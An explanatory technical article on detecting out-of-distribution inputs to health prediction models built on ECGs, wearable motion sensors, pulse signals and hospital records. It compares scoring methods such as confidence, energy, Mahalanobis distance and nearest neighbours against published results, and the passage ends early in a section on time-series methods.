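# Out-of-distribution detection for health prediction models on personal data

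## What out-of-distribution detection does and why health models need it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs to a machine-learning model that are unlike its training data. In health care, the input might be an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), half a minute of motion data from a phone or a set of entries from a health record. The model returns a diagnosis, a risk or an estimate such as blood pressure. It will return an answer for any input in the right format, whether or not its training data included anything similar, and the answer looks the same either way. An OOD detector works alongside the model and scores how unfamiliar each input is, so that the system can withhold a doubtful answer or attach a warning.

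A phone test for Parkinson's disease shows what can go wrong without out-of-distribution detection. The model classifies accelerometer readings, which record movement, as either Parkinson's or no Parkinson's. It was trained on data from 3,100 people, some with the disease and some healthy, who stayed at rest while the phone recorded for 30 seconds. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on recordings of healthy people doing activities such as walking, jogging and cycling. The model correctly answered "no Parkinson's" for only 45.83% of one collection and 10.00% of another. (These percentages equal 11 in 24 and 1 in 10, and the collections had 24 and 10 participants, so the figures probably count people and the samples are small.) Presumably the training recordings contained little vigorous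 movement apart from tremor, so the model classified other vigorous movement as Parkinson's too.

### How far accuracy falls

Exercise is a gross mismatch for a test that people take at rest. Park and colleagues also tried three health models on data much closer to what the models were trained on, where the task stayed roughly the same and only the data source changed.

| Model | Accuracy on data from the training source | Accuracy on data from another source |
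|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, from images | 92.05% | 74.00% |
| Lung sounds, from audio | 78.50% | 2.10% |
| Parkinson's disease, from motion | 82.01% | 26.67% |

The table is good enough as early evidence that a change of source can ruin a model, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular product would lose. The lung model chooses among four classes, so random guessing would score about 25%. Its score of 2.10% means that it misclassified recordings from the new stethoscope almost systematically. The second skin dataset labels lesions only as malignant or benign, while the model had learned seven lesion types, so some of the drop may come from the change of task. The second Parkinson's dataset contains healthy people imitating patients' movements, so the correct answer is debatable.

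A newer experiment on wearables isolates the cause better. Tang (2026), in *REFIT*, trained a model to recognise 33 physical activities from nine motion sensors on the arms, back and legs. The experimenters attached every sensor for the training recordings. For the test recordings, the same people put on three of the nine themselves, without guidance on exact placement, and accuracy was 58.4%. Re-estimating the averages and spreads the model uses to normalise its signals raised accuracy to 83.0%, and also rotating each sensor's axes back to their training orientation raised it to 96.3%. The people and the kind of sensor had not changed, so most of the loss came from how the three sensors were positioned on the body. Tang calls this kind of change silent because the model still produces a prediction for every window, the short stretch of recording it takes as one input.

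Models that use other personal measurements have the same weakness, though less uniformly. Many watches shine light into the skin and record the pulse as changes in the reflection, which researchers have tried to use to estimate blood pressure. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, trained five models on hospital recordings. Without calibration to the individual, the best model's average error for systolic pressure was 13.9 mmHg on new data from the same collection. On outside collections, its average error ranged from 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg, according to the survey by Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026), *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation*, so it sometimes did better on outside data. Errors tended to be larger when a collection's blood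 pressures differed more from those in training, so an outside group whose pressures resemble the training data can be an easy test. Potail and colleagues also report that Weber-Boisvert's group trained models on intensive-care patients and tested them on people seated in a clinic, then did the reverse, and the models lost nearly all their predictive power in both directions.

Models can lose accuracy on new data even when the obvious characteristics of the two datasets match. Abdalazim, Alchieri and colleagues (2025) collected a sleep dataset deliberately similar to an existing one in its devices, region and participants for *The Impact of Domain Shift on Predicting Perceived Sleep Quality from Wearables*. Models trained on a whole population still lost up to 18.54 percentage points of accuracy on new data.

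Some models, however, tolerate unfamiliar inputs quite well. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* reports that *AiTiALVSD*, a model that checks ECGs for weak pumping of the heart, kept most of its accuracy under nearly all of 12 simulated mix-ups of the electrode cables. Electrical noise from muscles did more harm, lowering the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly cleared from 94.0% to 84.7%. A person looking at the trace might well find the swapped cables stranger than the noise. An unfamiliar input is a reason to doubt a model's answer, but how strong a reason depends on the model and the kind of unfamiliarity.

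### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector has a scoring function *s* and a threshold *t*. The function gives each input *x* an OOD score *s(x)*, which rises as the input looks less like the training data. The detector flags the input if *s(x)* > *t* and otherwise treats it as familiar, or in-distribution. What to do with a flagged input is a separate choice. One option is to withhold the prediction, which means not showing it or not acting on it.

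*Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this form for wearable heart monitors. The detector scores each ten-second window of the ECG, and the diagnostic model runs only on windows that score at or below the threshold. In one version, a small neural network learns to turn familiar windows into lists of numbers that lie close to a fixed central point. The OOD score of a new window is the squared distance between its list and that point. Other detectors compute a score from the prediction model itself, often from its features, which are the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input before computing its final answer.

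An input can be unfamiliar because of covariate shift or because it belongs to an unseen class. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same. Abdalazim and colleagues give the example of a sleep model trained on one age group and used on another. The physiological signals differ, but the possible answers are still good and poor sleep. A new watch sensor would have a similar effect. An unseen class is a disease or activity that was missing from the training data, so the model has no label for it. For example, a lung-sound model from before 2020 has no label for COVID-19, so it can't identify the disease even from a clear recording.

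OOD inputs also vary in how far they are from the training data. Near-OOD inputs differ slightly, like breathing recorded through another brand of stethoscope. Far-OOD inputs differ grossly, like speech or laughter fed to the same lung model. Park and colleagues found that the model would classify these sounds as crackles or wheezes. Either kind of change can be near or far. An unseen heart disease in an otherwise ordinary ECG is near-OOD, while a photograph of a face in a skin-lesion app is far-OOD. The skin model in their tests labelled every face as a vascular lesion.

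Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect, so the choice of test data matters. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier time-series work for taking its unseen classes from entirely different datasets. Brain and heart recordings, for example, differ so much in basic statistics that almost any detector can separate them. Gungor and colleagues instead trained on half the classes in a dataset and used the other half as OOD inputs, so both came from the same kind of source. This is closer to what a heart monitor's detector faces, since most of its inputs will at least be heartbeats.

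Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The false-flag rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Suppose a team tests a watch ECG detector on 1,000 familiar windows and on 200 windows from watches worn loosely. If it flags 50 of the familiar windows and 160 of the loose ones, its false-flag rate is 5% and its detection rate is 80%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

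Researchers also use two summary figures that let them compare detectors before anyone has settled on a threshold:

- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For the watch, it is the chance that a random loose-watch window scores above a random well-fitted one.
- FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. The watch detector lets 40 of 200 loose windows through at that setting, an FPR95 of 20%. Some papers, including that of Park and colleagues, print the complement (here 80%) under the name "TNR at TPR 95%".

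A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR95, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. One detector that Park and colleagues tried on the face photographs had an AUROC of about 80% but an FPR95 of 100%. The faces mostly scored as stranger than the skin lesions, but a threshold set to accept 95% of lesions also accepted every face.

### Disease, confidence and drift

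An OOD detector flags inputs that differ from a model's training data, whether or not the patient is ill. It is easily confused with an illness detector, partly because some researchers build illness detectors by training on healthy recordings only and treating whatever deviates as suspect. But a sick patient's data can be entirely familiar to an OOD detector. Ibrahim and colleagues worked with 21,799 ECGs in five broad categories, one normal and four of disease, including heart attack. They ran the experiment four times, each time leaving a different disease out of training. The same ECG showing only a heart attack is therefore OOD in one version and familiar in the other three. A low OOD score means that the diagnostic model was trained on similar recordings, not that the patient's heart is healthy.

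People also confuse the model's confidence with familiarity. Confidence measures how strongly the model favours one of its labels, so it cannot identify a disease that has no label. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, this is true even when the recording is clean, and neural networks can make confident errors on shifted data. Confidence can also be low on a familiar recording, for example one on the borderline between two well-known heart rhythms.

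Tang's experiments show how a model's confidence can differ from its familiarity with the input. One comparison method tried several corrections on the data from each motion sensor, such as turning or mirroring its axes, and kept whichever version made the activity model most confident. It should have left unaltered data alone, but it applied a needless correction 65.3% of the time, because for most of these sensors some distortion of good data raised the model's confidence. Confidence does carry some information about familiarity, and several OOD scores start from it. The terminology can be confusing, however. Park and colleagues rescaled their OOD scores to run from 0 to 100, with 100 as most familiar, and called the result a "Confidence Score", although it measures how familiar the input is.

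Drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed model receives, so detecting it involves comparing many inputs, whereas an OOD detector judges one window from one person. A firmware update that raised every heart-rate reading by two beats a minute could shift the data for all users while each reading still looked ordinary. Conversely, one recording from a watch on a bedside table is plainly OOD but makes no visible difference to the average of a million users. Even a confirmed shift across a site does not necessarily make predictions worse. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports tests on tissue images from different sites. Every shift-detection method could distinguish the new sites from the original one, but the shift alone did not reliably indicate whether the model's performance would suffer. Monitoring for drift needs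 its own statistics, such as the proportion of unusable windows, which the wearables review *From Biosignals to Bedside* recommends tracking as devices and behaviour change.

### What is different about personal data

A technician attaches the electrodes for an ECG in a hospital, but patients recording at home do it themselves. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026), a review of wearable ECGs, lists the consequences as movement, variable electrode contact and interference from the surroundings. Training data often come from hospitals, where conditions are more controlled. Users may also misunderstand what an app needs and, for example, submit a photo of a face to a skin-lesion checker.

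Devices vary in ways users would not think about. Moving a motion sensor to the other side of the body mirrors its signal, which a simple correction can address by flipping the sign of certain axes. Tang applied one fixed version of this correction to five datasets. It suited four, but it lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 36.3% on the fifth, whose wrist sensors had their axes laid out differently. Devices also change after a model's release, and El-Medany and colleagues warn that a successful test on one device does not guarantee the same performance after a firmware update or on the next generation of hardware.

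Then there is the person. Someone's resting heart rate or gait can be far from the population average and perfectly normal for them. A detector trained on a population may flag such a person every day, which is one reason for keeping a personal baseline, a statistical description of one person's own past readings. A subtler difficulty runs the other way. Two people can have similar optical pulse signals and different blood pressures, as Potail and colleagues note, because the signal also depends on things like the stiffness of the arteries. Both signals look familiar, and a detector that sees only the signal has no means of telling that the model's answer fits one person and not the other. This seems to me—

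more than any flaw in a particular score—a limit of the method itself.

Labels, the true answers used to check predictions, come late or never. Checking a blood-pressure estimate takes a cuff, and checking a sleep score takes a questionnaire the next morning. Few users will supply either for long, so a company may have no direct measure of its model's accuracy after release. An OOD score is appealing partly because it needs no label from the user.

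The data are also sensitive. Potail and colleagues note that privacy rules make it hard to pool waveform recordings across institutions, which leaves training sets narrower. The same rules complicate detection, because a detector has to compare a user's data with training data that the developer may not be allowed to put on the user's phone. Publishing only summary statistics of the training data helps, and differential privacy can strengthen the protection by limiting how much a published result depends on any one person's data. A number called epsilon sets that limit.

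### Where unfamiliarity comes from, and who can put it right

A high OOD score does not by itself reveal its cause, and the useful response depends heavily on the cause.

| Source of unfamiliarity | Example | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor contact or movement | A loose watch; a dry electrode | The user, by refitting the sensor and keeping still |
| Wrong position or orientation | A watch on the other wrist; a strap sensor put back turned | The user, with clear instructions; sometimes software |
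| Wrong activity or subject | Cycling during a resting test; a face in a skin-lesion app | The user, by repeating the test as intended |
| New device or firmware | A different phone microphone; a new watch sensor | The developer; the user only by switching to a supported device |
| Unrepresented population | Darker skin than any in the training images | The developer, with broader data and retraining |
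| Unseen disease | A lung infection that training left out | Nobody at the moment of measurement; a clinician has to assess the patient |

Software can correct for some misplaced sensors without the user's help. Tang's method restored accuracy to near its normal level in 84.2% of cases where a sensor's data came from the opposite side of the body, but in only 1.41% of cases where they came from a different body part. An arm and a leg move differently, and rotating the axes can't convert one's data into the other's. In such cases, it makes sense to ask the user to put the sensor back.

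Users can correct a mistake only if someone or something points it out. In the hospital that *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal* examined, the ECG machine's built-in software recognised none of the misplaced electrodes that human readers had agreed on. Even correctly placed electrodes can give unstable results. In *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions*, Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial ECG machine that estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on a four-level scale. Moving the chest electrodes up or down by one rib space often shifted the result by two or three levels, but so did repeating the standard recording about 15 minutes later, for 4 of the 30 participants. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the repeat scored 0.47, the upward move also 0.47 and the downward move 0.33, with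 wide margins of error. A detector that caught every misplaced electrode would therefore still leave much of the instability in place.

Advice to try again is useless and rather insulting to people whose population is missing from the training data. Park and colleagues describe a skin-lesion model trained only on pale skin. A user with darker skin could take a flawless photograph and still have it flagged, because the training data included no skin like theirs. Developers can sometimes rule out such cases in advance. The maker of the atrial fibrillation software excludes people who are under 40 or have a pacemaker or certain other conditions. But a rule like that depends on what someone types in. Hamada and colleagues got results for their younger participants by entering their age as 40. One of these participants, a healthy 28-year-old volunteer, went from the lowest risk level to the highest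 between two standard recordings.

A flag needs the most careful wording when the cause may be a disease absent from the model's training data. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that a rejected recording gets no prediction but may still be clinically relevant. If a flag persists after the user has refitted the sensor, sat still and recorded again, the easily corrected causes become less likely, and a patient with symptoms should not take "unable to analyse" to mean "nothing found".

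## Scoring an input with the prediction model's own outputs and features

A team can often add an OOD score to a finished classifier without retraining it, because the score can be computed from numbers the network already produces. For example, a model might sort ten-second ECG windows into four heart rhythms. The network turns each window into features, perhaps 512 numbers, and its last layer combines these into four logits, one per rhythm. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the model predicts the rhythm with the largest probability. Some OOD scores are computed from the logits or probabilities, and others from the features. Many of the original papers give their scores the opposite sign to the one used here.

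### Confidence and energy

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, which is what people usually mean by a model's confidence. If *f*ᵢ is the logit for label *i*, the probability of that label is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all labels. The OOD score is 1 minus the largest *p*ᵢ, and the developer has to store only a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this score as a baseline and also showed its main weakness. They fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the score separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. The 91% is useless as a probability of being right, but a threshold can still make use of the ranking. The ranking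 gets worse for near-OOD inputs. When a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text received blog posts, the AUROC was 61%.

Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a two-label model gives logits of (4, 0) for one ECG window and (2, −2) for another. Both pairs differ by 4, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982 each time. The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits:

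*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

The logarithm of the sum is 4.02 for the first window and 2.02 for the second. Their energies are therefore −4.02 and −2.02, and the second window counts as less familiar because its energy is higher. The full formula also has a temperature setting, which has no effect at its default value of 1. Again, the developer stores only a threshold.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares confidence and energy in a network that recognises everyday objects. The network's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for an image from a collection of house numbers, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of OOD images, switching from confidence to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections.

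It is less clear why the level of the logits should indicate familiarity. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training examples. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if 10 is added to every logit, so the loss does not directly determine the level. Familiar inputs often do get larger logits, but a developer has to check this for each network. If a two-label network's logits always sum to zero, as in (2, −2), energy ranks inputs exactly as confidence does.

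The energy score has a worse problem with models that have only one output, such as the Parkinson's network that Park and colleagues tested. With a single logit *f*, the energy formula reduces to −*f*, so the recordings with the highest output for Parkinson's are also rated the most familiar. Jogging misclassified as tremor would therefore pass as ordinary data.

### Distance from the training data

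Features carry more information than logits, since the last layer keeps mainly what separates the known labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training features by a mean for each class, μ(*c*), and one shared covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new input with features *z*, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

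*M*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*z* − μ(*c*))ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − μ(*c*))

The inverse matrix *C*⁻¹ shrinks distances in directions where the training data vary a lot. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have means of 0 and variances of 4 and 1. In ordinary distance, (2, 2) is 2.83 from the mean and (4, 0) is 4. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 + 2²/1 = 5 and 4²/4 + 0 = 4, so (2, 2) is now farther from the mean. It is one standard deviation out on the first feature and two on the second, while (4, 0) is two out on the first feature only.

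The method earned its reputation with two additions to the basic formula. Lee and colleagues computed the distance at several layers of the network, and they slightly altered each input before scoring it. They tested an object classifier with images of house numbers as the OOD data, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. With the final features alone, the method detected 54.5% of the OOD images. Combining layers raised this to 91.5%, and altering the inputs as well raised it to 96.4%.

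The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class's features are normally distributed, forming elliptical clouds that all have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether their network's features were normally distributed and rejected that assumption. In their comparison, the score accepted 9% of house-number images as in-distribution, but 84% of scene photographs. It did even worse with ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, in Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Its average AUROC was 61.5% with one network and 45.9%, worse than guessing, with another, compared with 82.0% and 73.3% for plain confidence. The score also relies on an inverse covariance matrix, which is unstable when features nearly duplicate one another and does not exist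 when there are more features than training records.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignores class labels did almost as well as the original. A model without classes, such as one that estimates blood pressure, can therefore use the score with a single mean.

The *k*-nearest-neighbour score avoids assumptions about shape by keeping the features of every training input. Sun and colleagues rescale each feature list to length 1 and measure the distance from the new input to its *k*-th closest training example:

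*s*(*x*) = ‖*z*/‖*z*‖ − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

Here *z*₍ₖ₎ is that example's rescaled feature list. The experiments used *k* = 50 with 50,000 training images. Setting *k* well above 1 prevents a single corrupted training record from making similar corrupted inputs look familiar. On the same network, this method's average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis and 38.0% for energy.

Those averages include the scene photographs, 48% of which still got through. The method also depends heavily on how the network arranges its features. When Sun and colleagues trained the network to pull examples of the same class together, the average FPR95 fell to 11.1%, but a team with a finished model doesn't have that option. The rescaling also makes the feature lists (1, 1) and (10, 10) identical, so the score misses a fault that multiplies every feature by the same amount.

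### Activity patterns and reconstruction error

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, look for unusual combinations of activity inside the network. A layer of an ECG network contains many channels, each responding to some pattern as it moves along the recording. Let *F* be a table of their activity, with one row per channel and one column per moment. The Gram matrix of order *p* is

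*G* = (*F*ᵖ (*F*ᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/*p*)

where the powers apply to each entry separately. With *p* = 1, two channels with activities (1, 2) and (0, 1) at two moments get the entry 1×0 + 2×1 = 2. The entry is large when both channels are active at the same moments, and higher orders give strong activity more weight.

Before release, the developer records the smallest and largest training value of every entry for each class. To score a new input, the detector looks up the ranges for the predicted class and adds up how far the entries fall outside them, after adjusting for differences between layers. If the training range for the two channels above was 3 to 8, their value of 2 would add to the score, but a value of 5 would not. Sastry and Oore report that the method detects far-OOD inputs especially well. Because the ranges depend on extremes, one faulty training recording can permanently widen a range.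 The method can also miss an input whose entries are each within range but form a strange combination.

Reconstruction error starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The developer keeps the main directions as the columns of a matrix *U*. As *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sets out, the detector compresses a new feature list onto those directions, rebuilds it and measures what is missing:

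*e*(*x*) = ‖(*z* − μ) − *UU*ᵀ(*z* − μ)‖

where μ is now the mean over all training inputs. The idea is that familiar inputs vary mostly along the main directions, so the compression loses little of them.

PCA reconstruction error detects departures from the main directions but misses extreme values along them, as the two-feature example shows. Suppose the developer keeps only the direction with variance 4. PCA then reconstructs (2, 2) as (2, 0), an error of 2, and reconstructs (4, 0) exactly. It also reconstructs (40, 0) with an error of 0, even though that point is 20 standard deviations from the mean and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 400.

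Kernel PCA can follow curved patterns in the features, but the exact version compares every pair of training inputs, so 50,000 inputs need a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes an approximate version that needs less computation because it uses 2,000 to 5,000 landmark points. This version has more settings to tune, which is a problem for a team with no examples of the OOD inputs its model will receive.

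Wang and colleagues obtain the main directions from the weights of the network's last layer instead of from training features. Their score, *ClaFR*, is the length of the feature list after projection onto those directions, and a low value, rather than a high one, suggests an unfamiliar input. This is useful for health data because the developer doesn't need access to training records. On ImageNet, its average AUROC with one network was 89.3%, the highest of the eleven methods compared. However, the number of useful directions cannot exceed the number of labels. ImageNet's labels allow up to a thousand directions, but a model with one output has only one, so the score measures little more than the size of the logit.

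Storage varies enormously between the methods. The figures below assume 512 features, four labels and 50,000 training windows, and leave out the threshold.

| Score | What the developer stores | Approximate quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy | Nothing more | None |
| Mahalanobis | Four class means and a covariance matrix | 133,000 numbers |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | Features of every training window | 25.6 million numbers |
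| Gram | Two bounds per pair of channels, for each class | 17,000 numbers for one 64-channel layer and one order |
| PCA error, 50 directions | The mean and the directions | 26,000 numbers |
| *ClaFR* | Directions computed from the model's weights | At most 2,048 numbers |

### How the scores did on health data

Nearly all the results so far come from photographs. Park and colleagues reported early results for health data in 2021, when they added Mahalanobis, Gram and energy scores to their skin, lung and Parkinson's models. The table gives detection rates at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

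| Model | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Related skin images | 10.1% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| Skin | Faces | 100% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Skin | Everyday objects | 99.8% | 95.1% | 5.1% |
| Lung | Another stethoscope | 45.6% | 41.8% | 7.3% |
| Lung | General sounds | 98.0% | 96.6% | 8.1% |
| Parkinson's | Imitated symptoms | 98.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |
| Parkinson's | Activities, 24 people | 100% | 100% | 0% |
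| Parkinson's | Activities, 10 people | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Mahalanobis and Gram scores caught nearly all the far-OOD data but did much worse on the closer mismatches in skin images and lung sounds. The lung model misclassified nearly every recording from the other stethoscope, yet either detector would have passed more than half of them. The skin result is harder to interpret because Park and colleagues describe the related collection as an earlier version of the training collection, so many of its images may have been in-distribution. The near-perfect results on imitated symptoms may partly reflect differences in how the phones recorded the two datasets.

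A detector that flagged inputs at random would catch 5% at this threshold, so the energy score was close to useless on six of the eight collections. The zeros for physical activities, many of which the model classified as Parkinson's, may be due to the model having a single output. The skin and lung models have seven and four labels, so this can't explain the failures there. Park and colleagues used the energy score without the extra training that Liu and colleagues recommend to widen the gap between familiar and OOD inputs.

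An energy score did better in a later ECG study, at least on some diseases. In *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify heartbeats, leaving certain types out of training. Before computing the energy, they capped the value of every feature, a technique called *ReAct* that stops a few extreme features from producing misleadingly large logits.

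| Unseen beats in the test data | Collection | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, energy with capping | FPR95, energy with capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block and atrial premature beats | MIT-BIH | 70.4% | 97.3% | 5.7% |
| Ventricular premature beats | MIT-BIH | 71.8% | 84.9% | 55.0% |
| Atrial premature beats | INCART | 14.3% | 69.6% | 100% |

(The paper numbers its tasks differently in different tables. The rows here follow from matching its percentages to its counts of beats.)

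The low FPR95 in the first row mostly reflects one condition. Of the 1,331 unseen beats, 1,254 were right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction that changes the shape of the beat. The other 77 were atrial premature beats. An FPR95 of 5.7% means that 76 unseen beats went undetected. These may have been atrial premature beats, although the count alone doesn't prove it. In the INCART result, every atrial premature beat went undetected at the same setting. A likely reason is that these beats differ from normal ones mainly in arriving early. Yu and colleagues cut the recordings into 260-millisecond windows, which are too short to show the gap since the previous beat, so no score computed from them can recover that timing.

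Several of the paper's figures also overstate the method's performance. Yu and colleagues chose the ceiling by trying different values on test data that included the unseen beats, which a developer could not do for a disease nobody has anticipated. They stress that the area under the precision–recall curve, another summary of ranking, was 99.75% on INCART, but guessing would score about 99.4% because that share of the test beats was familiar. They also credit capping with raising the AUROC for ventricular beats from 54.3% to 84.9%. The detection error was about 21.2% both with and without capping, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC as low as 54.3%, so the 54.3% may be a misprint and the benefit of capping much smaller.

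The two studies suggest that a score's reputation is a poor basis for choosing it. The energy score missed almost every face photograph but caught most cases of one heart condition. A developer has to test a score on the specific diseases and devices that the product might encounter, and check the results for each separately, because a pooled figure can hide a condition that the detector misses entirely.

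### Health records, risk scores and survival models

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a model's confidence and other measures of uncertainty, including disagreement among several networks, could identify unfamiliar patients in tabular health records. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using two American databases with 21,139 and 38,072 stays. They summarised each stay in 588 numbers.

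One test multiplied a randomly chosen variable by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a unit error might. Most models became more confident as the value became more extreme, and the AUROC fell well below 50%. If a model's logit for death equals one standardised blood measurement, for example, a value of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a value of 20 gives one of almost exactly 100%. The model has learned a boundary between low and high risk, and its confidence keeps rising with distance from that boundary, even far beyond any patient in the training data. Combining several networks tends to widen the uncertain region near the boundary, but the combined model is still confident far from it. In the same test, two simple methods that modelled the records themselves, one of them a probabilistic form of PCA, did detect the corrupted values.

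Real groups of patients were harder to detect than corrupted values. Ulmer and colleagues left groups defined by characteristics such as ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission out of the training data, then tried to detect them. Only newborns stood out. Even the two methods that had caught the corrupted values failed on the other groups, possibly because these patients were scattered among the rest even when many of their individual measurements differed on average.

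Missing a group matters only if the model performs poorly on it, as it did on emergency admissions. In this group, the chance that the model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived was 71–74%, compared with about 85% for patients overall. The uncertainty measures were barely better than guessing at identifying these patients, so a hospital would have received poor predictions without warning.

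Those models chose between two outcomes, but regression and survival models have no competing labels for softmax to compare. A regression model returns a quantity, such as blood pressure, and a survival model returns a risk score or a curve showing the chance of surviving to each date. Even when a risk score is a probability, it measures the patient's risk, not the model's confidence in that estimate. Treating a 3% risk of heart attack as 97% confidence, and a 50% risk as total uncertainty, would ignore how many similar patients the model had learned from.

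In *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, Lu and Ishwaran (2026) adapted the softmax score for comparison by using the distance between a prediction and the average training outcome. This score would flag a high-risk patient even if the patient was very similar to those in the training data. They mention two newer efforts on medical tables, the Chameleons benchmark and ODROP, which trains a separate filter for models of disease onset, but neither provides a score designed for regression or survival models.

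Ordinary distance needs no labels, but it gives irrelevant columns as much influence as relevant ones. Lu and Ishwaran's own method, *OutPro*, uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to decide which columns matter. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "over 60 and with high creatinine", that groups patients with similar outcomes. The method works in three steps:

1. It removes one variable's condition from a rule, so that more training patients satisfy it. If the outcomes in the group consistently change, the variable matters for prediction and gets a weight. Variables with little effect drop out.
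2. It takes the rules that a new patient satisfies, again removes one condition at a time, and counts how often each training patient satisfies the loosened rules. If a training patient appears *n* times, and a share *p*ₛ of those appearances comes from loosening variable *s*, the patient's closeness is *W* = *n* × Σₛ *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ).
3. It selects the training patients with the highest *W*, by default a tenth of the training set up to a limit of 5,000. The OOD score is the new patient's average distance from them, using only the variables that matter and their weights.

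Suppose there is one rule with three variables. Patient A satisfies the rule whichever condition is removed, so *n* = 3, each share is a third and *W* = 3 × 2/3 = 2. Patient B satisfies it after two of the three removals, so *W* = 2 × 1/2 = 1. A counts as closer to the new patient than B, even if their ordinary distances are equal. The developer has to keep the forest and the relevant columns of the training records.

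Lu and Ishwaran tested the method on 61 regression datasets with artificial anomalies. *OutPro* ranked best when the anomalies changed how variables relate to each other or pushed values beyond the observed range. Older detectors that ignore the prediction task, such as Isolation Forest, ranked higher when the anomalies were unusual values within the range. The test favours *OutPro* somewhat, because the anomalies affected only variables that another algorithm had selected as predictive. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing the variables. A plain nearest-neighbour score on the same weighted variables had an average rank of 2.33 among five variants, against 1.84 for the full method and 4.19 for nearest neighbours on all columns. A small team might reasonably start with the plain score on the weighted variables.

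Lu and Ishwaran's clinical example shows how easily an OOD score can be over-interpreted. From 6,142 patients with oesophageal cancer, they held out those with deep tumours and affected lymph nodes whose surgeons had removed at least a certain number of nodes, and trained the forest on the rest. As they raised that minimum, the held-out patients scored as less out-of-distribution, and they take this as support for removing about 30 nodes. But raising the minimum also moved similar patients, with fewer nodes removed, into the training set. That alone could make the remaining held-out patients score as less out-of-distribution, whether or not the surgery helped them.

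*OutPro* can't detect a difference that the inputs don't show, such as different blood pressures in people whose pulse signals match. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before, the old model will overestimate their risk, and their OOD scores won't change.

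## Methods built for time series from wearables and phones

A watch or phone records a time series, a list of readings in order, and much of the information is in their order and timing. If a heart-rate sensor freezes and reports 72 beats a minute for a whole window, each reading is ordinary, and only the lack of variation between them reveals the fault. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) call such a window a temporal OOD input, meaning one that appears normal when the order of its readings is ignored. In their medical example, a single stride from a person with Parkinson's disease can last as long as a healthy person's, so it takes a run of strides to tell the two apart.

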